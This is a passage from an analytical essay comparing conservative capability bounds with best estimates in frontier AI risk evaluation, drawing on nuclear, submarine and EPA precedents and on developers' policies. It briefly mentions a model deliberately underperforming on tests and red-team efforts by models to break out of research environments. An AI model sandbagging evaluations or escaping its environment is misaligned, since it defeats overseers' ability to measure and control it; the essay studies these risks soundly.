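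The new policy is built around Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every few months. Each report describes what the models can do, how someone could use them to cause harm and which protections are in place, and assesses the overall risk. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps this structure and includes rules for outside review.

Moving from ruling out a capability to assessing overall risk is, in one respect, a move towards best estimates. An evaluator who has to rule something out looks for evidence that a model falls below a threshold. If they can't find it, they learn little about how dangerous the model is. An evaluator who has to assess the overall risk must say something about how large that risk is, even when the capability tests are ambiguous.

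But a best estimate in the nuclear sense also needs a quantified uncertainty and a limit to compare it with, and the NRC would not accept a reactor analysis without them. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 described that risk as very low but not completely negligible. This is a judgment about the real level of risk, and the report supports it with pages of argument, but a reader can't tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million, or how far off Anthropic thinks the estimate might be.

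Anthropic's old policy was mainly about capability, while its Risk Reports are about harm after safeguards. Anthropic can therefore assume the worst about what a model can do and still estimate the overall risk realistically, if it has good evidence about its safeguards. It still uses capability thresholds, as its June 2026 decision on Claude Sonnet 5 and automated research showed.

Version 3 changed more than the format, but it did not introduce BEPU. In that version, Anthropic also dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, so an unresolved question about capability now has fewer automatic consequences. A more informative report could support better decisions, but the old rule had the advantage of committing Anthropic to a response before it knew the result.

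### The EU Code's estimate and margin

The closest thing to the nuclear combination is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed it. According to the European Commission, the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". Three measures in the chapter deal with uncertain results.

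Measure 3.4 requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may give a probability distribution or a range of percentages, but they may also use a word such as "moderate" or a grid that combines ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact".

Measure 4.1 covers the decision about whether a risk is acceptable. Developers normally define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, at least one of which the model has not reached. When they compare the model with these tiers, they must include a safety margin that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

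- the source of the risk may change, for example because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment;
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because testers under-elicited the model or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards may fail, for example because someone gets around them.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify its decision in a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office. The report must detail the safety margins and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

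Together, these measures require an estimate, a margin and an explanation of the margin. The reference to past accuracy most resembles nuclear practice, where engineers run their code on old experiments and record its errors. A developer could similarly check how much its earlier models improved after their release evaluations. If the typical gain was 8 points and the largest was 20, the developer would have some basis for choosing a margin.

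The Code is much looser than the reactor rule, however. Measure 4.1 requires the safety margin to be appropriate for the risk and to take the listed uncertainties into account. The margin does not have to be a number, although Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes developers as having to "quantify" it. Measure 3.4 also does not require the estimate to be free of deliberate pessimism. A developer could inflate the estimate and then add a margin for the same uncertainty, or report a raw test score as its estimate and rely on the margin for everything else.

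In the hacking example, the raw score is 40 and the threshold is 60, so a developer could report a margin of 20 points. If it added the expected gains from better prompting, fine-tuning and progress, its estimate would be 50 and the margin would be 10. If it used the 95% upper value of 58, the margin would be 2. All three margins describe the same model and evidence, so a margin means little unless the developer explains what the estimate includes.

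The estimate and the margin can also refer to different things, since Measure 3.4 is about harm, while the tiers in Measure 4.1 are mainly about capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to meet the Code, links the two. OpenAI says it estimates severity and probability for three of the four risks it covers, and is still working out an approach for the fourth, harmful manipulation. Where practicable, it expresses these estimates through tiers that describe what a model can do. The middle cyber tier, for example, covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. The tiers show roughly how capable a model is but give no figure for how likely harm would be.

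OpenAI also commits to "appropriate safety margins". As an example, it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This rule determines how OpenAI treats uncertain results, but it does not specify how far below the threshold an estimate must be. How cautious the rule is depends on how much evidence OpenAI requires to rule something out. In the hacking example, some people would consider a 2.3% chance of exceeding the threshold small enough to rule that out, and others would not.

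The Code is similarly ambiguous. Under one of its opening principles, developers will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. No finite set of tests can do that in the strictest sense, so the AI Office and the developers will have to settle on a lower standard. Outsiders may not see that standard, because developers send their Model Reports to the AI Office and need to publish only summaries, and only when necessary for dealing with the risks.

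### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

A developer makes a precautionary designation when it treats a model as past a threshold because it cannot rule that out. This applies bounding to the decision, so the developer does not have to claim that the model is dangerous or raise its estimate from 50 to 70.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case whose outcome is known. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, based on a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinions. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that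 did not meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced the suspicion with a finding. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score is hard to interpret, because the model may have seen the answers in training and may be more capable than the test can measure. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating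 system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

These results show that the precaution was reasonable, and they are far stronger evidence than a high score on a multiple-choice test. They still do not strictly meet the definition, which refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of "all severity levels". The results cover a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system, all important targets. OpenAI based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole, as its framework allows, so even the later finding involved some judgment about how far to generalize from a handful of successes.

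The case also shows that a designation can disrupt work and that its consequences are flexible. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. The 2025 framework had called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, though OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI instead paused some training for two weeks, held back certain larger runs for longer, and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. By September 1 it considered the safeguards sufficient for release, but it had not yet published the promised rewrite of the framework.

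The earlier step, from below High to High, is harder to follow. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model in cybersecurity, also as a precaution. By August it was describing GPT-5.6 Sol as assessed at High. Because GPT-5.6 Sol is a later and stronger model, its abilities do not show whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the threshold or whether OpenAI was one or two releases early. The August assessment does make the February decision look sensible. The case of Claude Opus 4 is even less settled, because Anthropic found the evidence on biology so ambiguous.

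A precautionary designation is more likely to lead to a public finding if it was correct than if it was unnecessary. One working attack on a hardened browser directly proves an ability, so a correct designation can be confirmed within weeks, but no failed test can refute a mistaken one as conclusively. The developer also has less need to investigate once the safeguards are running, so unnecessary designations tend to stay in place. Counting the confirmed cases would therefore make this kind of caution look more accurate than it is.

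A developer that concedes a model has a capability must also justify releasing it on other grounds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described new "safety cases", stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. It continuously has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research environment, so it must now also decide how much to infer from a failed attack.

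## The case for conservative bounds

When OpenAI's models try and fail to break out of their research environment, either the barriers are strong or the models missed a way through. Failure in an ordinary capability test is just as ambiguous. People who favor conservative bounds want developers to respond to that ambiguity by erring on the side of overestimating what the model can do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe and leaves it to the developer to argue convincingly that it is safe enough.

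### Five premises

The case for bounding has five premises, and each faces a serious objection.

1. Missing a catastrophic capability costs far more than a false alarm. A critic can accept this and still want a realistic estimate, with the caution left to the decision. A defender of bounding can answer that executives who are eager to release a product will remember a reassuring estimate and forget the caveats, so it is safer to put the caution into the number. That answer depends on how a particular company behaves, and it is weaker where decision-makers take uncertainty seriously.

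2. Tests tend to show less than a model can do, because of the elicitation gap. A critic can reply that tests also flatter some models, for example when a model saw the answers in training or when the tasks are tidier than real work. But evaluators can look for those errors by writing new and more realistic tasks. They have no similar check for a prompt that nobody has tried.

3. Attackers choose their best method, not an average one. Suppose nine ways of prompting a model let it solve 30% of hacking tasks and a tenth lets it solve 70%. The average is 34%, but an attacker who knows the tenth method gets 70%. Most attackers would never discover it themselves, though they don't need to if someone else publishes it. There is a limit to this reply. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, note that highly skilled attackers may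 find it easier to do the work themselves than to invest heavily in a model that is no better than they are. The premise therefore supports assuming the best method that a particular kind of attacker would plausibly use, which may be well short of the best conceivable one.

4. Nobody has a validated model of capability from which to derive an uncertainty range. Reactor engineers compared their computer codes with experiments before relying on the calculated spread. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, avoid a numerical risk limit because it would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour" that AI evaluation has not reached. But bounding needs numbers too. If an analyst doesn't know how much attackers gain from fine-tuning, how does she know that an allowance of 10 points is enough? She can reply that a safe value takes less knowledge to choose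 than an accurate one, and that spare caution may cover effects nobody has modeled, such as the one behind the fuel conductivity error. This is only a partial answer. Reactor engineers knew roughly how much heat the fuel would produce before they added 20%, whereas an allowance for an unknown prompting technique is closer to a guess.

5. A fixed pessimistic rule is easier to check than a distribution. If the rule is "add 30 points to the score", an outsider needs only the score and some arithmetic. To check a claim of 95% confidence, the outsider has to examine the data, the statistical assumptions and whatever the developer left out. Buhl and colleagues agree that regulators can verify specific rules more easily and enforce them more consistently, but they warn that rules can contain loopholes and go out of date. A developer could, for instance, add the 30 points to a test on which its model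 happens to do badly. Outsiders can at least see a published rule, criticize it and notice when someone changes it.

The premises about tests and attackers are the strongest, because they give a reason to expect errors in one direction. Setting a bound also requires an estimate of how large those errors are, which the premises don't provide.

### A safety case for cyber capabilities

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, wrote a safety case template for cybersecurity. The template uses an inability argument, in which the developer has to show that the model could not do serious damage even without safeguards.

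The developer begins with risk models, each combining a kind of attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must examine at least the "easiest" risk models, those in which causing harm requires the least sophisticated abilities.

Testers can't attack a real power grid, so they choose proxy tasks next. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests the ability to find flaws, and another tests the ability to exploit them. The developer also needs to know how people at different skill levels would score without the model, preferably from experiments and otherwise from expert estimates.

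An evaluation might have volunteers use the model through a chat window, or have the model work as an agent, alone or with occasional hints. Testing only through chat is not enough, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that is more capable than the attacker. For the most demanding risk models, testers should add tools and supporting software, fine-tune the model, and keep improving their methods until further effort brings little gain.

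Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the challenges alone and 25% with the model, while "cybersecurity apprentices", the next skill level up, solve 45%. The template defines uplift as raising someone to the performance of a higher skill level, so the developer could claim that the model gives non-experts no uplift. The developer then argues that a model that gives no uplift on the challenges would also give none in the real attack, and that a model that can't enable the easiest attacks probably can't enable harder ones.

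These figures are invented, but they show that an analysis can choose a pessimistic scenario and still define harm leniently. The non-experts' success rate has more than doubled, and a large number of slightly better attackers could do real damage. Goemans and colleagues recognize this gap and call for a fuller account of uplift that includes larger and more frequent attacks.

A model's failure at an easier task is convincing evidence that it would fail at a harder attack when the attack includes that task. A model that cannot find a flaw, for example, cannot carry out an attack that depends on finding one. The inference is weaker when "easy" means easy for people, since an AI model may fail a beginner's puzzle and still be good at reading complicated code. It is weaker still when the attacker is an expert rather than a novice, because an expert might need help with only one laborious stage.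 A model that is useless to a novice could still make an expert more dangerous, so the developer would need a separate risk model for experts.

The threshold has to account for most of the remaining uncertainty. Attackers may keep a good method secret, and a state agency may have a private database of software flaws to train on. For both problems, Goemans and colleagues recommend "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds", so that some improvement after release would not make the model dangerous. In the example, the developer might set the limit at 35% instead of 45%. The paper gives no method for deciding how much lower the limit should be. An illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues is more specific. Its buffer covers a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, as well as further training with over 10% of the original training compute. Once progress exceeds the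 buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case.

The template does not extend the inability claim to new kinds of attack that nobody has thought to test. For these, the developer monitors how people use the model and must be ready to withdraw it. This approach does not work once the developer has published the model's weights, because other people will have copies.

Goemans and colleagues also point out that their template treats each claim as either true or false. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. They suggest that future versions assign probabilities to the claims, which would move the template towards the uncertainty analysis it was meant to avoid. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that people who set out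 to prove a system safe may produce a persuasive argument and leave plausible failures unexamined.

### How the US Navy certifies submarines

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. It had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, workers inspected 145 of them with ultrasound, on the condition that this would not delay the ship, and found that 14% were substandard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that this rate implied more than 400 substandard joints across the submarine. The Navy believes at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room.

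Within two months, the Navy created a safety program called SUBSAFE. Its narrow purpose is to keep water out of the submarine and ensure that the crew can bring it back up if water gets in. The Navy certifies the design, materials, fabrication and testing of every part that matters to this purpose. Workers must produce "objective quality evidence", such as a signed weld record or the result of a pressure test, and independent reviewers check it. Without that evidence, the Navy will not certify the work, in Sullivan's words, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

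According to Touzet and colleagues, SUBSAFE does not use probabilistic risk assessments for certification because nobody can verify them. Engineers use them selectively for technology with no track record, such as lithium-ion batteries that might catch fire. The figure of 400 bad joints shows why both kinds of evidence are useful. This statistical estimate was a good reason to inspect the other joints, but it could not show that any particular joint was sound.

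The program's record is impressive. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. At that rate, it would have lost about 13 more by the time Sullivan testified in 2003, but it lost only one, the USS Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. The program may not explain all of the improvement. Submarine technology was also getting better, and according to NAVSEA, the Navy command that oversees the program, the loss of the Thresher also led to widespread reviews of designs and specifications. The program's strict rules also had to be enforced. In the mid-1980s, reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements.

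AI developers could adopt the same standard of evidence. An auditor can check which tools the testers used, how long they worked and whether they fine-tuned the model, and can read transcripts of the model's attempts. Goemans and colleagues recommend this kind of independent review.

The comparison fails because tests can prove less about an AI model than about a submarine. The Navy limits how deep a submarine may go, and physics determines the pressure at that depth, so engineers know the greatest load a joint must withstand in normal service and can test the joint at that load. AI testers don't know the most skillful attempt anyone will ever make to misuse a model. Their records can prove that they tried hard, but not that a better attempt would fail. Touzet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI in general. They favor strict guarantees for the most severe risks but consider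 a purely rule-based approach unworkable today, partly because nobody can list every credible accident for a system with so many uses.

### Whether tests can establish an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations cannot establish any upper bound on capability. Testers have no principled way to know when they have reached a model's best performance. Further training or a new way of using the model can turn failure into success. For example, new supporting software raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting one class of flaw from 5% to 71%. A model can also pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might still complete the whole task. Barnett and Thiergart think that more thorough testing of the present kind cannot solve this problem.

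They are also skeptical of safety buffers. A buffer works if a milder "precursor" ability appears long enough before the dangerous one for developers to react. But the gap may be smaller than expected, or one improvement may produce both abilities at once.

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse. Developers need to know only what human attackers could get out of the model, so a model's failure on a test is informative if the testers are better at elicitation than the attackers. Testers may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they lose these if someone steals the weights. They can probably outdo amateurs but may not outdo a state agency, whose methods are secret. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet the condition. The exception does not apply to a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because the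 model might use abilities that no tester found or deliberately do badly on the test.

If an upper bound means proof, they are right. Failed attempts can still be good evidence, however. Let p be the probability, before testing, that a model has a dangerous ability, and d the probability that the testers would find the ability if it were there. If they find nothing, and the test never gives a false positive, the probability that the model has the ability becomes:

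p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p is 30% and d is 80%, the result is about 8%. If d is only 20%, the result is about 26%, and the developer has learned very little from the test. Barnett and Thiergart's argument is most damaging here, because testers who can't tell how close they came to the model's best performance will struggle to estimate d. This problem affects best estimates as much as bounds.

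In the hacking example, the bounding analyst measured 40, added 30 points and reported 70 as a "conservative" result. If Barnett and Thiergart are right, this result can support only the claim that attackers with specified skills, tools and access are unlikely to get more than 70 out of the model before a certain date, not that the model's capability is at most 70. The analyst would have to withdraw even this limited claim if someone stole the weights or published a much better technique.

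Their objection matters much more when an analyst wants to clear a model than when she wants to restrict it. The total of 70 is above the threshold of 60, so she recommends stronger safeguards, and she would still do so if the 30-point allowance turned out to be too small. If another model scores 20, the same allowance brings it to 50 and she clears it, but that decision is safe only if attackers cannot gain more than 40 points over the test. Calling the allowance conservative does not make this true, so she needs evidence of how much capable users have gained over earlier tests.

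## The case for best estimates with stated uncertainty

Suppose the bounding analyst collects this evidence and finds that capable users typically gained 10 points over earlier tests, and gained more than 18 points on only one model in twenty. She could use these figures to justify an allowance, or she could report them as they are. People who favor best estimates want her to report them. Their case has five premises:

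1. When a result includes an unknown amount of pessimism, nobody can tell how close the model is to the threshold.
2. Uneven pessimism directs safeguards towards the risks that analysts treated most pessimistically, which may not be the largest.
3. People stop believing warnings after repeated false alarms.
4. Caution belongs in the decision rule, where people can see it and debate it, rather than in the measurement.
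5. A stated uncertainty shows which research would reduce it.

All five came up in the 1980s and 1990s, in a dispute over how the US government estimated the risk of cancer from chemicals.

### Hidden pessimism in cancer estimates

The Environmental Protection Agency often had to estimate the risk from a pollutant using little more than tests on animals at very high doses. When unsure, it generally chose the assumption that gave the higher risk. It might assume that a factory ran at full capacity, that someone spent a lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot nearby, and that people were as sensitive as the most sensitive strain of animal. The agency called the result a "plausible upper bound".

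Nichols and Zeckhauser objected in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that these exaggerations multiply. Officials usually saw only the final figure, so they could not tell how large the total exaggeration was. A bound of 70 in the hacking example has the same drawback, because the model's best estimate could be 50 or 65, and the developer still has time to prepare only if it is 50.

To show how close the model is to the threshold, the bounding analyst would have to publish her best estimate of each gain as well as her allowances. If readers have only the allowances, they can subtract the total of 30 from her bound of 70, but that just gives them the raw score of 40, which nobody thinks is realistic.

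It is also unclear how much the EPA's figures exaggerated risk overall. Adam Finkel, then at the research institute Resources for the Future, pointed out in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* (1989) that the agency's methods left out some sources of risk, such as chemicals that people inhale while showering. One research group had found that the cautious predictions agreed fairly well with the human evidence for the roughly two dozen substances with good data on both animals and people. Readers objected in *Risk Assessment at OSHA*, a letter to the magazine that published Nichols and Zeckhauser, that the federal workplace safety agency already used best estimates.

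### Which risk looks largest

Officials can rank risks incorrectly when analysts exaggerate some more than others. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a substance A that is twice as dangerous as substance B. If an agency overestimates A by a factor of 2 and B by a factor of 10, B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. The agency may then ban B, and if people switch to A, more of them will get cancer.

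Their real example was the EPA's 1985 decision to reduce lead in gasoline. The agency expected 150,000 fewer children to have potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood, and possibly 5,000 fewer deaths a year from heart and artery disease. Critics warned that the change might increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from heavily exposed workers to the whole population, which was exposed to concentrations more than 1,000 times lower. Its estimate of deaths from lead covered only white men aged 40 to 59. The two figures were not comparable, but this did not lead to a bad decision. Even the exaggerated benzene risk from service stations was below four cases a year, and further analysis suggested that benzene emissions would probably fall.

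An AI developer could face a similar problem. Suppose its best estimates put a model at 55 in hacking and 45 in biology, with a threshold of 60 for both. Its analyst knows a lot about hackers' methods and adds 5 points for hacking. She knows less about biology, so she adds 25 there. The results are 60 and 70, so biology gets stronger safeguards first.

That may be the right order, because greater uncertainty is itself a reason for concern. If the standard deviation is 3 points for hacking and 15 for biology, the chance that the model is really above 60 is about 5% for hacking and 16% for biology. But if the standard deviation for biology is only 7 points, the chance for biology is under 2%, and hacking should come first. Readers can't tell from the allowances alone which standard deviation is correct.

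In 1994, a National Research Council committee reviewing the EPA's methods could not agree about conservatism, so its report included opposing appendices. In one of them, *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, Finkel (1994) proposed a remedy. He separated the *level* of conservatism, which is how unlikely the truth is to exceed the estimate, from the *amount*, which is the distance between the estimate and a central value. An agency could keep the level roughly constant across risks and let the amount vary. This would remove much of the distortion, but it would require a stated uncertainty for each risk.

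### False alarms

Nichols and Zeckhauser expected officials to start discounting estimates once they knew that scientists always inflated them. Officials would then rely more on what was affordable or politically convenient.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that if AI evaluations are too conservative, "they risk 'crying wolf'" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Their paper describes how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. The developer pays skilled people to get past the safeguards, records how long they take, and then uses a mathematical model to estimate how much less harm novices would cause if they had to spend that extra time. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Developers could respond to the uncertainty by choosing pessimistic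 inputs, but that could make the evaluation too conservative.

They give no evidence that false alarms have had this effect in AI, and their own safety case still relies on conservative assumptions at many steps. A supporter of bounding can also reply that a developer who says "we cannot rule this out" has not claimed that the model is dangerous. That reply works for the first few announcements, but if the developer says the same about every release, outsiders can't tell a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous from one with a 60% chance. Best estimates can lose credibility too, and one reassuring estimate before a disaster would probably do more damage than several false alarms.

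### Where to put the caution

A family might pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1-in-1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100. They pay the extra $100 because they dislike the risk, and needn't convince themselves that a fire is likely. Nichols and Zeckhauser want officials to treat health risks the same way, by asking scientists for a realistic estimate and then deciding openly how much to spend on avoiding the harm.

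They recommend the expected value, which is the average of the possible risks weighted by their probabilities. Suppose scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The expected value is about 2 in 100,000, which is about a fifth of the pessimistic figure and nearly twice the most likely one.

Finkel replied that best estimates also contain value judgments. An analyst who reports the median treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, however large they are, while one who reports the mean gives more weight to large errors. In his example of a lopsided distribution, uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction, the mean is about 14 times the median. He also doubted that officials could add a sensible margin afterwards, because only the analyst who has studied the pessimistic possibilities knows what the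 margin has to cover.

Finkel gave the example of a traveler who would rather be ten minutes early for a plane than ten minutes late, and therefore wants a pessimistic estimate of the journey. Two other committee members, McClellan and North, replied in *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment* that she would prefer to know that the drive normally takes about 30 minutes, with a 20% chance that traffic adds 10 to 30 minutes and less than a 5% chance that the trip takes over an hour. Their answer seems better when someone can supply the probabilities, because a traveler with a flexible ticket can use the same forecast and choose a smaller margin.

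Finkel also wanted analysts to report distributions, so the two sides agreed on more than their appendices suggest. They disagreed about what to do when scientists have two incompatible theories, one implying a serious risk and the other almost none. Finkel would keep the pessimistic theory until a scientific consensus supported replacing it. McClellan and North would present both theories, perhaps with experts' judgments of how likely each is.

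AI evaluators have this problem when they suspect a hidden ability. Suppose there is a 75% chance that a model can solve 40% of the hacking tasks, and a 25% chance that an undiscovered prompt would raise this to 80%. The mean is 50%, but the true figure is either 40% or 80%, so an analyst who reported 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points would be badly wrong. The analyst should report both possibilities, and the 95% upper value would be 80%.

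Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that scientists had no objective way to judge those probabilities for the hardest steps in cancer assessment and would have to use experts' subjective estimates. They described their full proposal as a long-range goal.

### Choosing what to study next

A best estimate with stated uncertainty can also help researchers choose what to study. In the hacking example, the standard deviation of 5 points might combine 4 points of uncertainty about prompting with 3 about fine-tuning, since independent errors add as √(4² + 3²) = 5. If the best estimate stayed the same, resolving the uncertainty about fine-tuning would lower the 95% upper value from 58 to about 57, while resolving the uncertainty about prompting would lower it to 55. Prompting is therefore the better subject to study if both projects cost the same.

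McClellan and North used formaldehyde to illustrate the value of such research. The EPA's default method gave an upper estimate of 1.6% for the cancer risk at 1 part per million. Researchers then measured how much formaldehyde reached the relevant tissue. Measurements in rats lowered the upper estimate to 0.28%, and later measurements in monkeys lowered it to 0.033%. McClellan and North feared that Finkel's demanding standard for replacing a pessimistic assumption would discourage this kind of work.

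Finkel thought a pessimistic starting point would encourage further research. He believed that researchers already worked much harder to show that risks were lower than the EPA assumed than to show that they were higher, so the agency should start high and let them bring the estimate down. The same may be true of AI. A developer whose model has failed a pessimistic test has a commercial reason to pay for better evidence, while a developer with a reassuring best estimate has little reason to look for abilities its testers missed.

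### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, has tried to put this approach into practice. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks, each for a different scenario. The models estimate economic damage because, as Touzet and colleagues, also at SaferAI, argue, a capability score is an input to a risk model and does not measure the risk itself.

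For each scenario, the researchers first estimate four quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then estimate how AI would change them. With invented numbers, a simple version looks like this:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting the attack | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 15% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
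| Expected damage per year | $4 million | $13.5 million |

The chance of success depends on several steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code there. The researchers take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods.

The researchers link the "with AI" column to two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity, assuming that attackers have an AI that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a value from each range and calculates the damage. The researchers run the simulation separately for each expert and pool the results, so disagreement between experts makes the final distribution wider. This distribution gives the probability of different levels of annual damage. It could show, for instance, a 5% chance of losses above $60 million.

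In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled expected damage was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025. No single factor explained the increase, and AI did not consistently help either weaker or stronger attackers more. Because the method shows every estimate, a critic who thinks the total is too high can identify the number they dispute, which they could not do with a rating such as "moderate".

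The evidence behind the numbers is thin, though. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario. For the others, the researchers used language models playing the role of experts, and one person checked the results for implausible values. When the researchers compared the two methods, the models' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but their estimates of increases in quantities such as the number of attackers were often much smaller. The models' estimates also included less uncertainty, especially for more capable AI. This is a serious weakness, because the method's main advantage is supposed to be that it states uncertainty honestly. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions for now.

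SaferAI has also not yet checked the models against records of real attacks, and the models assume that defenses stay the same while AI improves. The models take test scores as inputs, so an elicitation gap makes the estimated damage too low unless the analyst adds uncertainty about the score. They cannot distinguish between two AI systems that both solve every task.

Nine scenarios also leave out many kinds of attack. SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), aims to map all possible risk scenarios for a model, whereas a safety case needs only those that bear on its argument. That may be impossible, because nobody can list every way a general-purpose AI might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work at SaferAI, also lists the validation of risk models among the questions that remained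 open after a workshop with 22 experts.

An analyst who reports best estimates honestly would therefore have to state wide uncertainty for many of today's models, and would then often recommend the same safeguards as an analyst who uses conservative bounds.

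## The case for combining bounds and best estimates

If the two analysts often recommend the same safeguards, a full realistic analysis of every model wastes effort. A developer could save that work for models whose classification it might change. Nuclear analysts do something similar, and they also mix realistic and pessimistic values within a single calculation. Some risk researchers go further and report ranges without choosing a single probability distribution.

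### Screening with a cheap bound

In the hacking example, the developer could start by testing each model and adding the bounding analyst's full allowance of 30 points. If the total is below the threshold of 60, the developer stops there. If the raw score is above 60, the developer applies the stronger safeguards, because an allowance for missed ability could only raise the score. Otherwise, the developer runs the expensive analysis and can treat the model as past the threshold until the results arrive.

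| | Far below | Near | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 12 | 40 | 66 |
| Score plus 30 | 42 | 70 | 96 |
| Realistic analysis | Not needed | 95% upper value of 58 | Not needed |
| Decision | No change | No change, but test again soon | Stronger safeguards |

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and OpenAI's indicative thresholds both work roughly like this, since evaluators can stop after a low score and investigate further after a higher one.

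The British nuclear guide from the Safety Directors Forum recommends bounding for convenience when it causes no problems. For example, an analyst can treat every radioactive source in a building as if it were the strongest one. The guide also describes a case in which analysts kept relying on a bound after it had become expensive. A store used fans to cool packages of self-heating radioactive material. Specialists put little effort into the question and replied four weeks later that they could not prove the packages would stay intact if the fans failed, so the safety analysts assumed a release. Several weeks later, the analysts found that they would need another fan with a separate power supply and a backup generator, and that the calculated risk would still be uncomfortably high. The specialists then did a more detailed analysis, which included the heat loss by conduction they had previously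 left out and showed that no release could reasonably occur.

If the assumed release had been mild enough to meet the safety criteria, nobody would have needed to answer the question. The guide does advise analysts to label such assumptions, because later readers may mistake them for realistic ones.

Screening fails if the quick bound is too low. Suppose a model scores 25 in biology. The allowance brings it to 55, so the developer clears it. If a realistic analysis would have given a best estimate of 35 with a standard deviation of 20, the model had about an 11% chance of really being above 60. The developer will never discover this mistake if it runs the full analysis only on models that fail the screen. It could guard against this by also running it on a random sample of the models it cleared.

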